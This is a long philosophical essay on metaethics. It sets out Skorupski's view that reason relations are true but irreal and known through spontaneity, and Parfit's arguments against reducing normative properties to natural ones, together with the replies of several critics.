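The relation of counting in favour is distinct from the facts that stand in it. Olson, in *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, gives the example of a headache, which is a reason for someone to offer the sufferer an aspirin. Neither the headache nor offering the aspirin is mysterious, though what it takes for one to count in favour of the other may be.

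### Truths that do not state facts

Skorupski argues mainly against what he calls global realism. Global realists hold both that every non-analytic assertion is a claim that some fact obtains and that facts don't depend on our knowledge of them. Skorupski believes that nobody who accepts both claims can explain how we know anything. According to Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh, Skorupski reads Kant as making facts about space and time depend on the mind, and Carnap as making facts depend on the rules of a language. Skorupski instead keeps facts independent of us and denies that every non-analytic assertion states one.

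Skorupski's position depends on a distinction between two uses of the word "fact". In the nominal sense, a fact is just a true proposition, while in the substantial sense it consists in existing things having certain properties. For example, a person may know that the evening star is a planet without knowing that the morning star is, though both are Venus. The two true propositions are two nominal facts, but there is only one substantial fact. Every truth is trivially a nominal fact, but Skorupski denies that every truth states a substantial fact.

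On Skorupski's view, something exists only if it has causal standing, which means that it can cause something or be an effect of something. The cause need not be one that science could describe, so if God created the world by an act of will, God exists. Suppose that bad wiring caused a fire in a power station. The state of the wires was also a reason to replace them, but the relation of being a reason did not cause anything. Skorupski concludes that reason relations, which he calls "irreal", do not exist, although many claims about them are true.

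Skorupski's view is easy to mistake for the error theory. Reisner (2013) explains in *John Skorupski's The Domain of Reasons* that both views imply that normative judgements can be true or false and that no robust normative properties exist. The error theorist infers that no claim about what anyone has reason to do is true. Skorupski avoids this conclusion by rejecting the correspondence theory of truth, on which every truth corresponds to a fact that makes it true.

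Skorupski rejects the correspondence theory for all truths, whereas Parfit gave up alethic realism only for some. Skorupski accepts that "the wires were badly insulated" is true only if the wires were badly insulated, but he regards this as a tautology that any theory of truth can accommodate. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh points out that rejecting the theory for all truths protects Skorupski from the charge of excusing normative truths from a demand that he makes of other truths.

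In *Normative Spontaneity* (2016), Skorupski describes the distinction between factual and normative questions as "a glimpse of the obvious". People ordinarily distinguish finding out what happened from working out what to do about it. But a robust realist can accept the distinction and say there are two kinds of fact, natural and non-natural. To show that truths about reasons don't state facts of any kind, Skorupski needs his account of how we know them.

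### A priori knowledge without a special faculty

Skorupski compares three models of a priori knowledge. On the model he calls intuitionism, a priori truths state substantial facts, which we detect with a receptive faculty, rather as we detect colours with our eyes. On the "no-content" view, a priori truths give no information about the world. The logical positivists held a view of this kind, claiming that such truths only reflect our use of words. On Skorupski's own model, a priori truths have content but do not state substantial facts, and we know them through what he calls pure spontaneity.

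The no-content view does not fit the basic truths about reasons if, as Parfit thought, they are synthetic. It may not fit analytic truths very well either. To conclude from the definition of "vixen" that all vixens are female, we have to make an inference, and the definition alone does not explain why we have reason to make it.

Skorupski's objection to intuitionism is a dilemma. If normative facts have no effects, no receptive faculty could detect them. If they do affect us, we need some reason to trust the effect, that is, to believe that the facts our normative impressions seem to reveal cause those impressions. Skorupski thinks the resulting knowledge would be a priori only if this belief were justified a priori, and no one can know a priori that one thing causes another. Either way, a receptive faculty could not give us a priori knowledge of reasons. He thinks the same problem affects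 all our knowledge. To learn anything by looking, I must have reason to believe that things are roughly as they look. If I could know about that reason only by detecting a further fact, I would need a reason to trust that detection, and so on without end.

The dilemma works against the view that intuition is a sort of sixth sense, but few intuitionists have held that view. Olson notes that the British intuitionists from Sidgwick onwards did not think that goodness or obligation causes our beliefs about it, and that A. C. Ewing explicitly denied this in 1959. Sylvan (2016), in *Skorupski on Spontaneity, Apriority, and Normative Truth*, describes a modern alternative that avoids the dilemma. According to the epistemologist Ernest Sosa, an intuition is an attraction to accept a proposition just because one understands it. It can give knowledge if it comes from an ability to tell true propositions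 of that kind from false ones. The ability explains why the belief is correct, and the fact does not need to cause the belief.

Skorupski has no objection to intuitions in Sosa's sense, but he adds an account of which ones to trust, based on Kant's distinction between receptivity and spontaneity. We are receptive when we judge on the basis of how something affects us, as when someone sees that it is sunny outside. A slightly deaf man who relies on his ears is an unreliable judge of what people said in a pub, because his receptive faculty is not good enough. He may also be an unreliable judge of who deserved blame for the argument at the next table, but Skorupski thinks this second failing has nothing to do with his senses, or with any faculty that receives signals from a realm of blameworthiness.

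A response is spontaneous if it comes in the right way from the person's own nature. It need not be quick or unreflective. The opposite is a factitious response, which a person has taken over uncritically from other people or which comes from something like wishful thinking. A student who admires a poem only because her teacher does has a factitious response. Conventional responses aren't spontaneous either, because they involve a form of receptivity. People who are disposed to drive on the left, for example, have noticed what other drivers do. Skorupski thinks that if someone understands a claim about reasons and is spontaneously disposed to accept it, this disposition gives them some justification for believing it.

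This justification is only a starting point, since spontaneous dispositions can conflict with one another. For example, most people who first hear that every condition determines a set, the set of things that meet the condition, find it obvious, but this principle leads to a contradiction. Applied to the condition of *not being a member of itself*, it gives a set that is a member of itself if and only if it is not. We therefore have to give up either the principle about sets or some principle of logic, and we can only decide which by further reflection. Moral convictions can conflict too, and Skorupski thinks we should deal with them in the same way, by thinking about cases and consequences until our dispositions are in harmony.

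According to Skorupski, anyone who judges that something is true is committed to thinking that other inquirers would agree, unless their evidence or reasoning was faulty. Evidence is not relevant to a purely normative claim, so the fault must then be in their judgement. Suppose I believe that next year's agony gives people a reason to avoid it now, whatever they presently want, and I meet a subjectivist who disagrees. I may be able to show that she is confused or repeating what she learned as a student. If I can't find any fault in her thinking, my belief is no longer justified. Sidgwick's condition about disagreement has much the same effect, and Skorupski regards Sidgwick's four conditions as an early version of his own account. He does not think there is any test beyond spontaneous judgement and critical discussion.

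In practice this may leave us knowing less about reasons than Skorupski supposes. He says we are justified in claiming to know a normative proposition if our disposition to accept it is spontaneous and survives discussion. But many of the claims philosophers most want to defend, including the claim about future agony, have not won general agreement despite much discussion. Defenders of these claims have to find a fault in their opponents' judgement other than their rejection of the claims.

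### Are all synthetic a priori truths about reasons?

Skorupski applies this account to every synthetic a priori truth, including some that don't seem to be about reasons, such as the truth that nothing can be red and green all over. He starts from the norm that a surface's being red all over is a sufficient reason to reject the supposition that it is green all over. If we suppose that an object is red all over, this norm allows us to infer that it is not green all over. We assumed nothing else about the object, so the same holds for all objects. We used no observations as evidence, and the conclusion is a priori because the norm is. Skorupski calls such a conclusion an offshoot of a normative truth.

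He treats necessity and possibility similarly. To say that something is impossible is to say that there is sufficient reason to exclude the supposition that it is true. This may be circular, because on his account our reasons for belief depend on which facts we *could* know, and "could" expresses a kind of possibility.

Sylvan accepts the explanation for colours but doubts that it works for the substantial claims of philosophy. A good test case is Skorupski's own claim that to exist is to have causal standing, which he regards as a synthetic truth that we know a priori. By his own account, it must be a truth about reasons or derive from one. The relevant norm might be that we have reason to reject the existence of anything that could neither cause anything nor be caused. But platonists about numbers and robust realists about reasons are not disposed to accept that norm, and it is not clear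 what fault Skorupski could find in their judgement without assuming that he is right about existence.

### Sylvan's dilemma

Skorupski's account of knowledge gives him an argument that reason relations do not exist. Its main steps, which Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh sets out in a slightly different form, are these:

1. We know some basic truths about reasons.
2. This knowledge comes from spontaneity, without any receptivity.
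3. We can know about existing things that are independent of our minds only through receptivity.
4. So reason relations either do not exist or depend on our minds.
5. They do not depend on our minds.
6. So they do not exist.

Robust realists will reject the third step, because they think normative facts exist and that we know about them even though they have no effect on us. Sylvan asks whether Skorupski can hold both the second step and the fifth.

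He worries that a response can come from my own nature and still be wrong. If I discover that a response is factitious, I have reason to distrust it, because factitious responses are unreliable. That suggests that a response must be spontaneous to be reliable. But it doesn't follow that spontaneous responses are reliable, and it is hard to see why they would be if truths about reasons are independent of us.

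Skorupski might say that spontaneity is a reliable guide to these truths. Sylvan thinks this makes sense only on a constructivist view, on which truths about reasons come from the nature of thinking agents, so we can learn about them by consulting our own nature. But Skorupski rejects constructivism. He might instead say that spontaneity justifies our beliefs without making them reliable, but then it wouldn't explain how we have knowledge, which he agrees requires reliability. Defining a spontaneous response as one that responds correctly to reasons wouldn't help. Sylvan thinks people can respond to reasons in this way only if they already know something about them, so the definition would presuppose the knowledge that spontaneity was meant to explain.

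In his reply, Skorupski denies that constructivism is the only alternative to receptivity. Knowledge does require reliability, but the example of the deaf man shows that a person can be a good or bad judge of something without having good or bad receptors for it. He also holds that if we are justified in believing something, we are justified in believing that we know it. So if discussion leaves us justified in believing that agony gives us reasons, we are also justified in believing that we are reliable enough to know it. He thinks constructivism tempts only people who assume that something must make truths about reasons true, and look for it in ourselves because they cannot find it elsewhere. On his view, if there is reason to feel grateful for a good turn, that is simply true.

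This reply shows that the two parts of Skorupski's view are consistent, but it doesn't explain why our spontaneous judgements tend to be right. We can explain why better hearing would make the deaf man a better judge of what people said. With blame, Skorupski can only say that other competent judges, who rely on the same kind of response, would confirm that someone is reliable. He thinks this circle is unavoidable, and he may be right, since we can't test our senses without using them either. But by using our senses we have learned enough about light, eyes and nerves to explain why our senses are mostly reliable. Our spontaneous judgements about reasons have not given us any comparable explanation of their own reliability.

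Sylvan also argues for constructivism from another idea that Skorupski finds attractive, that a fact is a reason for someone only if that person could recognise it as one. Skorupski imagines a man, Tom, who is good at logic and music criticism but can't feel gratitude. If the idea is correct, a favour gives Tom no reason to feel grateful or, by itself, to say thank you. It is still true that a favour gives reasons for gratitude to everyone who can recognise such reasons, but this truth doesn't apply to Tom. Sylvan suggests that constructivism would explain why reasons have this limit. Skorupski answers that the limit only restricts whom a truth is about, and doesn't imply that anything about those people makes it true.

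That distinction is sound, but it becomes harder to rely on when whole communities differ. Skorupski concedes that there could be thinkers so different in nature from us that different norms hold for them. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh objects that truths about reasons then look mind-dependent. Skorupski could treat these norms like the truth about gratitude, as truths about what is a reason for beings of a certain nature, which hold whether or not such beings exist. This would preserve their independence, but each community would then find exactly the norms that hold for it by consulting its own settled dispositions. A constructivist can easily explain this convenient match between natures and norms, but Skorupski needs some other explanation.

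### Meinong and objects that do not exist

Many philosophers find the idea of irreal objects hard to take seriously because it reminds them of the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong. In 1904 Meinong wrote, in a deliberate paradox, that we can truly say of some objects that "there are no such objects". Bertrand Russell's criticisms persuaded most English-speaking philosophers that his view was absurd.

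Skorupski (2013), in *Existence*, calls his position "somewhat Meinongian" and defends it with examples from fiction. Some characters in *War and Peace* existed, such as Napoleon, and others did not, such as Pierre. Two readers can discuss how attractive Pierre is, and each knows whom the other means. Skorupski thinks talking about something requires no more than this, so Quine's test is mistaken. Pierre is an irreal object, and so is a flying saucer that someone wrongly believes they saw. Both depend on minds, because there would be no Pierre if Tolstoy had not invented him and no saucer to talk about if nobody had believed in it. Reason relations are irreal too, but Skorupski thinks they do not depend on anyone's mind.

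Skorupski does not accept all of Meinong's objects. Suppose one person says, "You could have had children," and another replies, "They would have had a bad father." Both remarks may be true, but he denies that there are any merely possible children for them to be about. He also denies that the golden mountain is golden, because only things that exist can be made of gold.

This matters because Russell objected to a very generous principle, that for any description there is an object that fits it. One such object would be both round and not round. Another would be an existing golden mountain, so we could prove that a golden mountain exists just by describing it. Skorupski avoids these results in particular cases, but Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh complains that he never offers a general principle to replace Meinong's. Skorupski's only condition is that we can make clear to each other what we are talking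 about. We can apparently do that even for a reason relation that counts decisively both for and against the same act, which no theory of reasons should allow.

Skorupski could answer that whether a fact counts decisively both for and against an act is a normative question, and that we can tell by ordinary reflection on reasons that no fact does. That seems right, but then the true claims about reasons would determine which reason relations there are, and talk of irreal objects would only restate those claims. Skorupski says something close to this when he describes such talk as an innocent step up from talking about what is a reason for what.

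According to Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh, David Copp objects that the theory puts wrongness on a par with the properties of fictional characters. This objection fails as it stands, because someone can think that numbers and fictional characters are both abstract objects without thinking that numbers are fictional. But Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh raises a more precise version, about which irreal objects there are to talk about in other possible worlds. If they are the same in every world, Sherlock Holmes is among them even in worlds where Conan Doyle never lived, and it becomes unclear in what sense Holmes depends on minds while reasons don't. If they vary from world to world, Skorupski has to explain why the reason relations are the same in every world. He can't just reply that truths about reasons are necessary, because he explains necessity in terms of reasons.

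It is also unclear how much Skorupski disagrees with robust realists. Both hold that there are reason relations and that these have no effects, but robust realists say that the relations exist, while Skorupski concludes from their lack of effects that they do not. Olson suspects that there may be no real difference between these views. Skorupski's broad use of "cause" makes the disagreement harder to identify. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh suggests that if the word covers every way one thing can determine another, normative facts may well have causal standing, since the general truth that cruelty is wrong helps to determine that a particular cruel act is wrong. If it covers only ordinary causes, nearly all robust realists already agree that reasons have no causal standing.

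Olson adds that Mackie's main objections were never about causes, but about how facts could count in favour of actions independently of human desires and conventions, and why the normative features of an act depend on its natural ones. Skorupski claims to remove the second problem, because reasons are themselves facts and fixing the facts therefore fixes the reasons. Olson replies that fixing the fact that an act causes pain fixes a reason against it only if causing pain is necessarily connected to being such a reason, and Mackie's puzzle was about that connection. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh thinks Skorupski has a better answer, at least to the charge that reason relations are too strange to exist, because Skorupski can agree that they do not exist. This would satisfy a critic who only wants a short list of what exists, but not someone who, like Mackie, finds it hard to believe that anything counts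 in favour of an act regardless of what people want.

Skorupski insists that the disagreement about existence is more than verbal. A philosopher in Carnap's tradition would say that "exists" means one thing in physics and another in arithmetic, and there is no further question about what belongs to reality as a whole. Skorupski has some sympathy for this view but thinks it goes too far. If a physicist gives a public lecture called "The Nature of Reality" and talks only about matter, nobody complains that she has left out the reasons for keeping promises. He infers that we have a single idea of reality, which includes everything with causal standing and excludes reasons. But nobody would expect her to discuss prime numbers either, and a platonist can explain that by pointing out that lectures on physics are about physical things.

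## Parfit's arguments against reducing the normative to the natural, 1997–2019

Naturalists have a simpler answer to Mackie than Skorupski's. If counting in favour is a natural relation, it is not strange, and truths about reasons can state familiar kinds of facts. Parfit spent much of his last twenty years trying to show that this answer cannot be right. If it were, there would be no irreducibly normative truths, and so no need to ask whether such truths require anything to exist.

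Parfit's main target was non-analytical naturalism, which Moore's open question argument does not refute because the view does not define normative terms. A simple example is the claim that being what we ought to do is the same property as minimising suffering. Few naturalists would defend such a crude claim, but Parfit thought his arguments worked against every claim of this form.

### Rivers, sonnets and rockets

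Parfit first raised what he later called the Normativity Objection in *Reasons and Motivation*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Our concepts rule out some identities, even if nobody intends them as definitions. Heat could not have turned out to be a shade of blue, and rivers could not be sonnets.
2. In the same way, though less obviously, our normative concepts rule out any identity between a normative property and a natural one.
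3. So no normative property is a natural property.

The first step is that the meaning of "ought" limits which naturalist proposals could be true. A non-analytical naturalist might say that this meaning is irrelevant, because the proposal about suffering is not a claim about meaning. But someone who claimed that rivers are sonnets could not defend this by saying that it was never meant to be analytic. Before anyone knew about molecules, the concept of heat allowed that heat might be a kind of motion or substance, but it did not allow just anything.

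The second step is much harder to defend. According to Howard and Laskowski, David Copp grants in *Normativity and Reasons* (2012) that the concept of rightness rules out rightness being a rocket or a mountain lion. But Copp's own proposal, that rightness is a matter of conforming to standards that enable societies to meet their needs, is far more plausible than the proposal about rockets. If our grasp of the concept excluded both, we would expect them to sound equally absurd.

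Bedke (2020), in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, traces the problem to a confusion that also affected Moore. Our concepts do not commit us to any identity between a normative property and a natural one, which is why Moore's questions stay open, but it does not follow that our concepts exclude every such identity. Justice could not be the number 4, because that would be a category mistake. But an action can have both the property of minimising suffering and the property of being what we ought to do, so it is not a category mistake to say that these are one property.

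Many non-naturalists share Parfit's conviction but have no better argument for it. David Enoch, for example, finds normative facts "just too different" from natural ones. Naturalists have been impatient with this. Howard and Laskowski mention a journal referee who told one of them that Parfit's arguments against reduction were "frankly amateurish".

### The gap in the concept of heat

Parfit knew that naturalists would appeal to the discovery that heat is molecular energy. On the standard view, which *Properties, Concepts and Empirical Identity* questions, the concepts of heat and molecular energy are different but refer to the same property. Naturalists say that "what we ought to do" and some natural description also express different concepts but refer to the same property.

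Parfit replied that this discovery was possible only because the concept of heat has a special feature. In the relevant sense, "hot" means something like "having the property, whichever it is, that causes certain sensations, melts solids and turns liquids into gases". The concept describes a role but doesn't specify which property plays it. Physicists filled this gap when they found that energetic molecules have these effects.

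This discovery involves two properties: the property *that has* the effects and the property *of having* them. Parfit illustrated the difference with the Sun's brightness, which is the property that makes the Moon shine. Being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine, since the Sun would be just as bright if there were no Moon.

If we apply this distinction to the example about suffering, we get two claims:

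- Minimising suffering is the property *that makes* an act what we ought to do.
- Minimising suffering is the property *of being* what we ought to do.

The first claim is like the discovery about heat and would be important if true. But it is not a reduction, because on this claim one property gives an act a second, normative property, so Sidgwick could have accepted something like it. Only the second claim is a reduction, and the discovery about heat does not support it. Parfit thought that this distinction is easy to miss, and that missing it had misled some of the best moral philosophers. He accused Julia Markovits, for example, of conflating reductive and non-reductive subjectivism about reasons.

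One reply is that some normative concepts do have a gap. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew all the relevant facts, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids. Railton proposed that a person's good consists in what a fully informed version of that person would want his actual self to want. He defended this partly by pointing to what it explains. If Lonnie drinks clear liquids, he will feel better and may come to prefer them. So perhaps "good for Lonnie" stands for whichever property helps in this way to explain how people's wants improve with experience.

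Parfit could accept the whole explanation and still ask whether Lonnie has any reason to want what his informed self would want him to want. Railton could answer that this question shows only that we have two concepts. Parfit seems right that the discovery about heat is a poor model for reducing reasons, at least if the meaning of "reason" doesn't include a hidden description of a role. But this removes only one way of supporting a reduction. Parfit would need a further argument to show that identities are never true unless one of the concepts has a gap.

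### The Triviality Objection

Suppose a doctor has one dose of morphine left and two patients in pain. She works out that she would minimise suffering by giving it to the patient with burns, and then wonders whether that is what she ought to do. Someone tells her:

(A) When an act would minimise suffering, it is what we ought to do.

A non-naturalist who says this means that the act's effect on suffering gives it the further property of being what she ought to do. A naturalist instead explains (A) by this identity:

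(B) Minimising suffering is the same property as being what we ought to do.

Parfit's Triviality Objection is that (B) would deprive (A) of its point:

1. (A) is a substantive normative claim, and if it is true, it states a positive normative fact.
2. If (B) were true, (A) could not state such a fact.
3. So (B) is not true.

Schroeder explains in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?* that a claim is "substantive" if we might disagree with it or learn something from it. It is "positive" if it states or implies that things with a certain natural property also have some *other*, normative property. If (B) is true, the property that (A) ascribes to giving the burned patient morphine is one the doctor already knew it had. (A) would then state only the fact that acts that minimise suffering minimise suffering.

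Critics often take Parfit to be saying that (B) itself would be trivial. Janice Dowell and David Sobel answered him by describing ways in which an identity claim can be informative. Parfit replied that they had misread him. He thought (B) would be very informative, but that the information would be negative. The doctor would learn that being what she ought to do is not a further property beyond the one she knew about, and he thought this could not help her decide what to do with the morphine.

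Parfit also limited the objection to what he called Soft Naturalism, the view that all facts are natural but we still need normative claims to make good decisions. A Hard Naturalist, who thinks we could say everything worth saying without normative claims, could accept that (A) gives the doctor no further information.

Schroeder's own theory is that a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps to explain why the act would promote something she desires. He rejects the labels "soft" and "hard" and thinks the Triviality Objection is invalid. Parfit's definition requires a positive claim to imply that an act has some other normative property, but it does not require that property to be the one in the reduction. When we call something a reason, we usually convey that it is fairly weighty. Being weighty is a further normative property, so the claim can be positive even if being a reason is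 a natural property.

Parfit had expected a reply like this, and called the difficulty it faces the Lost Property Problem. The naturalist must say what the other property is and then reduce it too, and the objection will apply again. Schroeder answers that he has already explained the weight of reasons in terms of reasons. His theory therefore contains only one step from the normative to the non-normative, so there is no regress.

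Parfit also suggested that his first premise need only say that (A) *might* state a positive normative fact, and that if (B) implies that it could not, (B) must be false. Schroeder compares this with an argument about where Parfit was last week. Suppose we know only that he was in either Hawaii or Alaska. If he was in Alaska, he could not have been in Hawaii. For all we know, he might have been in Hawaii, but it does not follow that he was not in Alaska.

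Schroeder's point about weight is less helpful to a naturalist about "ought". When we say that the doctor ought to treat the burned patient, we are already saying how the reasons balance, so the naturalist would need to find another normative property for (A) to convey. But Schroeder's main complaint does not depend on weight. The first premise is convincing only if we read (A) as ascribing a further property of being what we ought to do, and someone who believes (B) has no reason to read it that way. Parfit's opponents can therefore reject the premise, unless Parfit has an independent argument that the properties are different.

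### Stating the same fact

A third argument concerns facts instead of properties. Its steps are:

1. When it is true that the doctor ought to treat the burned patient, this truth is a normative fact.
2. If (B) is true, the claim that treating this patient would minimise suffering states the same fact.
3. A claim that contains no normative concepts cannot state a normative fact.
4. So (B) is not true.

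The best reply uses Copp's distinction between worldly facts (states of affairs) and propositional facts (true propositions), which resembles Skorupski's between substantial and nominal facts. "Water is water" and "water is H₂O" state the same worldly fact but different propositional facts. If the argument is about propositional facts, its second step is false, since naturalists do not think the two claims about the patient express the same proposition. If it is about worldly facts, a naturalist will reject the third step, because we can use very different concepts to refer to the same state of affairs.

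Parfit also worried that if all facts were natural, we could state them all without normative concepts, and it would be unclear why anyone needs such concepts. This is his general case against Soft Naturalism. In *Non-Analytical Naturalism and the Nature of Normative Thought*, Laskowski takes Parfit to assume that we think normative thoughts in order to think about normative properties. A naturalist can reply that normative thoughts also have other uses, such as guiding choices.

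Copp also describes what we would lose without these concepts. Suppose wrongness is the property of undermining the general welfare. A person without the concept of wrongness could believe that torture undermines the general welfare, but not that torture is wrong. Nor could she have a policy of avoiding wrongdoing. She might know how to avoid undermining the general welfare without understanding that this is how to avoid doing wrong.

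Parfit counted Copp as an ally because of Copp's distinction. Copp did not see himself as one, because he thought that only worldly facts matter for ontology and that they are all natural. Their exchange exposes a difficulty in Parfit's position. Parfit held that irreducibly normative truths have no ontological implications, so he could not say that they are extra worldly facts. But if they are only extra true propositions, most non-analytical naturalists already believe in them.

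### Jackson's argument from supervenience

So far the naturalist has only been defending the possibility that two concepts pick out one property. Frank Jackson tried to prove that they do, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He started from supervenience, the principle that there is no normative difference without some other difference. If the doctor ought to give the morphine to the burned patient, then any doctor in a situation exactly like hers in every non-normative respect ought to do the same. Hardly anyone denies this. Jackson spoke of "descriptive" properties, meaning those that we can ascribe without using ethical words. His argument goes like this:

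1. If two possible acts are exactly alike descriptively, including everything about the worlds they belong to, then either we ought to do both or neither is something we ought to do.
2. Take every possible act that someone ought to do, and describe it and its world completely in descriptive terms. Call these descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.
3. Every act that someone ought to do fits one of these descriptions, because that is how we compiled the list.
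4. Every act that fits one of them is an act that someone ought to do. It is descriptively just like an act on the list, so by the first step it cannot differ from that act normatively.
5. So, necessarily, an act is what someone ought to do if and only if it is D₁ or D₂ or D₃ and so on.
6. If two predicates necessarily apply to exactly the same things, they ascribe the same property.
7. So being what someone ought to do is the descriptive property of being D₁ or D₂ or D₃ and so on.

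The list would be infinitely long, and some philosophers doubt that such a jumble is a real property. Jackson thought that the items must share some pattern. We learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be hard to explain without such a pattern.

The sixth step is more doubtful, and the whole argument depends on it. If (A) is a necessary truth, and minimising suffering is the only thing we ought to do, then "minimises suffering" and "is what we ought to do" apply to the same acts in every possible world. The sixth step would then take us to (B) without the list. Even a strict non-naturalist who accepted this step would have to become a naturalist once she found the correct moral principle.

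Parfit gave the example of the phrases "the only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4", which both necessarily apply to the number 2. Yet being the only even prime does not seem to be the same as being the positive square root of 4, since the first depends on what divides a number and the second on what we get if we multiply it by itself. Jackson's defenders say that only the concepts differ, and that both phrases ascribe the same property to 2.

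Parfit responded by distinguishing several senses of "property". In one sense, necessarily coextensive concepts always pick out the same property. In another sense, which he called pleonastic, "only even prime" and "positive square root of 4" ascribe different properties, and saying so carries no further commitment. He could therefore accept Jackson's conclusion in the first sense and deny it in the second.

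This answers Jackson, but it weakens the Normativity Objection. As Bedke notes, the claim that normative properties differ from natural ones is not very interesting if we use "property" in such an undemanding sense. It is then close to the uncontroversial claim that the concepts differ. Robust realists avoid this problem because they think normative properties are distinct parts of reality. Parfit did not believe in such parts of reality, so he could not use them to explain how the properties differ.

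### Smith's analysis of reasons

Jackson's argument leaves open which natural property being a reason is. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith offers an answer and denies that the concept of a reason is indefinable. He starts with reasons for belief. David Hume seems to have thought that one fact is a reason to believe another only if the first entails the second. This is too strict, but Smith thinks a better analysis along the same lines, in terms of evidence and probability, is within reach. If we could analyse reasons for belief but not reasons for desire, "reason" would be a ragbag concept, like *being a number or a dog*, so he expects that we can analyse reasons for desire too.

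Smith borrows the next step from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Many attitudes can be correct or incorrect. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person is trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. A reason for an attitude is then evidence that the attitude is correct, so all reasons are ultimately reasons for belief. Smith adds that something is desirable if we would desire it if we were fully informed and rational, and on his view being rational means having a maximally coherent mind.

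Smith thinks that, on this view, a perfectly coherent person could not be indifferent to future agony. A rational person has the ability to believe for reasons and the ability to satisfy her desires, but these can conflict, as in wishful thinking. He suggests that they fit together only in someone who strongly wants not to interfere with these abilities, in herself or in others. Since agony would interfere with them, anyone fully rational would want to avoid it. Smith, who counts himself a subjectivist, concludes that we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony. He complains that Parfit never considered that subjectivists might derive this conclusion from their theory instead of assuming it.

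That complaint is fair, but Smith's explanation is not very convincing. He claims that we have reason to avoid agony because it disrupts our thinking and planning, but a painless coma would disrupt them even more. When Markovits suggested that wanting to avoid agony makes our desires more coherent, Parfit answered that our reason is given by the agony itself, by our having sensations we intensely dislike. That also seems the right answer to Smith. He could revise the details, but any theory of this kind will have to explain our reason to avoid agony by what makes a mind coherent, rather than by the agony itself.

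### Two attempts to rescue the Normativity Objection

Howard and Laskowski, who are friendly to reduction, think Parfit noticed that it has a real difficulty explaining how we know that rightness is not a yellow rose. Many naturalists have modelled moral words on Saul Kripke's account of names and of words like "water". On the simplest version, a moral word means only the thing it stands for, which is whatever people first applied it to. But if someone tells you that Bill is not a yellow rose, you can't judge whether this is true until you know who or what Bill is, since somebody may have given that name to a favourite rose. If "rightness" worked like "Bill", we would have to investigate the world to find out that rightness is not a rose, which is absurd because anyone who understands the word already knows this.

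Naturalists can avoid this by adding a description to the meaning of the word. If "right" means something like "the kind of act that a maximally informed observer would want to do", for instance, we can know a priori that roses are not right, because they are not acts. Howard and Laskowski argue that this leads to a second difficulty. They ask us to consider these claims:

- That it is Monday does not explain why seven is prime.
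- That it is Monday does not partly explain why we ought to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain.

Howard and Laskowski think that, if we ought to maximise this balance, anyone who understands the second claim can see that it is true, just as with the first. They explain this with a distinction from Kit Fine. "Socrates exists or he does not" is true in every possible world, but what makes it true varies, because he exists in only some of them. "Socrates is identical to himself" is true however things turn out, and we can call such truths "unworldly". Fine imagines God deciding which world to create. God can settle whether Socrates exists, but cannot make it the case that two and two are four. Howard and Laskowski argue that basic moral principles are also unworldly, and that this is part of the principles' meaning. The facts that scientists study are located in space and time, so basic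 moral principles cannot reduce to them.

Howard and Laskowski admit that this does not exclude every form of naturalism. A naturalist could allow natural facts that are not about who or what is where and when, though Howard and Laskowski doubt that this view would differ much from non-naturalism. A naturalist could also reject Fine's distinction, or say that our knowledge about rightness and roses is synthetic a priori.

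Bedke objects that even if the argument works, naturalists have a simpler reply. Perhaps the basic principle sums up particular facts, such as that a certain execution was wrong and that it was wrong to deny Sally the vote, and natural facts fully explain each of these. More importantly, an unworldly truth can be about natural properties. It is true however things turn out that something is luminous if and only if it radiates light, but being luminous is a natural property. A principle about what we ought to do could be unworldly in the same way, even if being what we ought to do were a natural property.

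Howard and Laskowski's argument may therefore be more useful to Parfit in defending his claim that no part of reality makes basic moral principles true. That claim gains support if the principles are true however things turn out in the world, but this does not show that the properties they mention are irreducible.

Bedke thinks that the objection needs a much stronger premise. He calls his improved version the Argument from Normative Transparency:

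1. Normative concepts reveal the nature of the properties they ascribe, and we can describe this nature only in normative terms, for instance as authoritative guidance.
2. No natural property has a nature that we can describe only in normative terms.
3. So our concepts rule out that a normative property is a natural one.

If the first premise is true, normative concepts are more like the concept of pain, as Philip Goff understands it, than the concept of water. We can have the concept of water without knowing anything about hydrogen or oxygen, but Goff holds that we know what pain is through feeling it. Some philosophers have similarly claimed that we know what canary yellow is through experiencing it.

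Bedke doubts that the first premise is true, although he thinks it is the best that Parfit's side can do. It is unsurprising that we know the nature of pain by having it, since pain is a state of mind, but the wrongness of an act is not a state of the mind that judges it. Introspection also does not seem to show that our concepts are transparent. Elizabeth Anscombe examined the moral "ought" and found only a "mesmeric force" left over from an abandoned way of thinking. Horgan and Timmons looked carefully at their own moral experience and concluded that they could not tell whether it purports to be about properties in the world.

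A better defence of the premise starts from the fact that when we think of something as a reason, it strikes us as having authority over what we do. This appearance needs explaining, and perhaps the explanation is that reasons do have this authority and our concept represents them accurately. Naturalists have often said instead that we project our feelings onto the world, as if staining or gilding it. Bedke points out that these are metaphors, and that naturalists still need to explain how our feelings could produce this appearance.

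Parfit could not easily have used this argument, because Bedke's first premise is about properties that belong to the world. A robust realist can say that our concepts show us what these properties are like. A non-realist cognitivist thinks there are no such properties, and so must either weaken the premise or find another argument.

### Would nothing matter?

In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) called naturalism and non-cognitivism "close to Nihilism". He wrote that if there were no irreducibly normative truths, he, Sidgwick and Ross "would have wasted much of our lives".

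Parfit's reasoning depends on the distinction he had drawn against Hare, between caring about something and its being worth caring about. He thought that reducing reasons to facts about our desires would leave only the caring. What it is like to be in agony would then give us no reason to want to avoid it, and "if even agony doesn't matter, nothing matters".

Schroeder first points out that even if naturalism implied that Parfit had wasted his life, this would be no evidence against naturalism, since brilliant people can waste their lives. He then argues that Parfit did not waste his. He reasons that Parfit's earlier book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was one of the century's most important contributions to thinking about what we ought to do, that progress in such thinking is among the things that matter most, and that nobody who contributes so much to it has wasted his life. None of these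 premises refers to irreducible truths. They would be hard to defend if the error theory were true, or if moral claims were mere exclamations, but most current naturalists and expressivists accept all of them.

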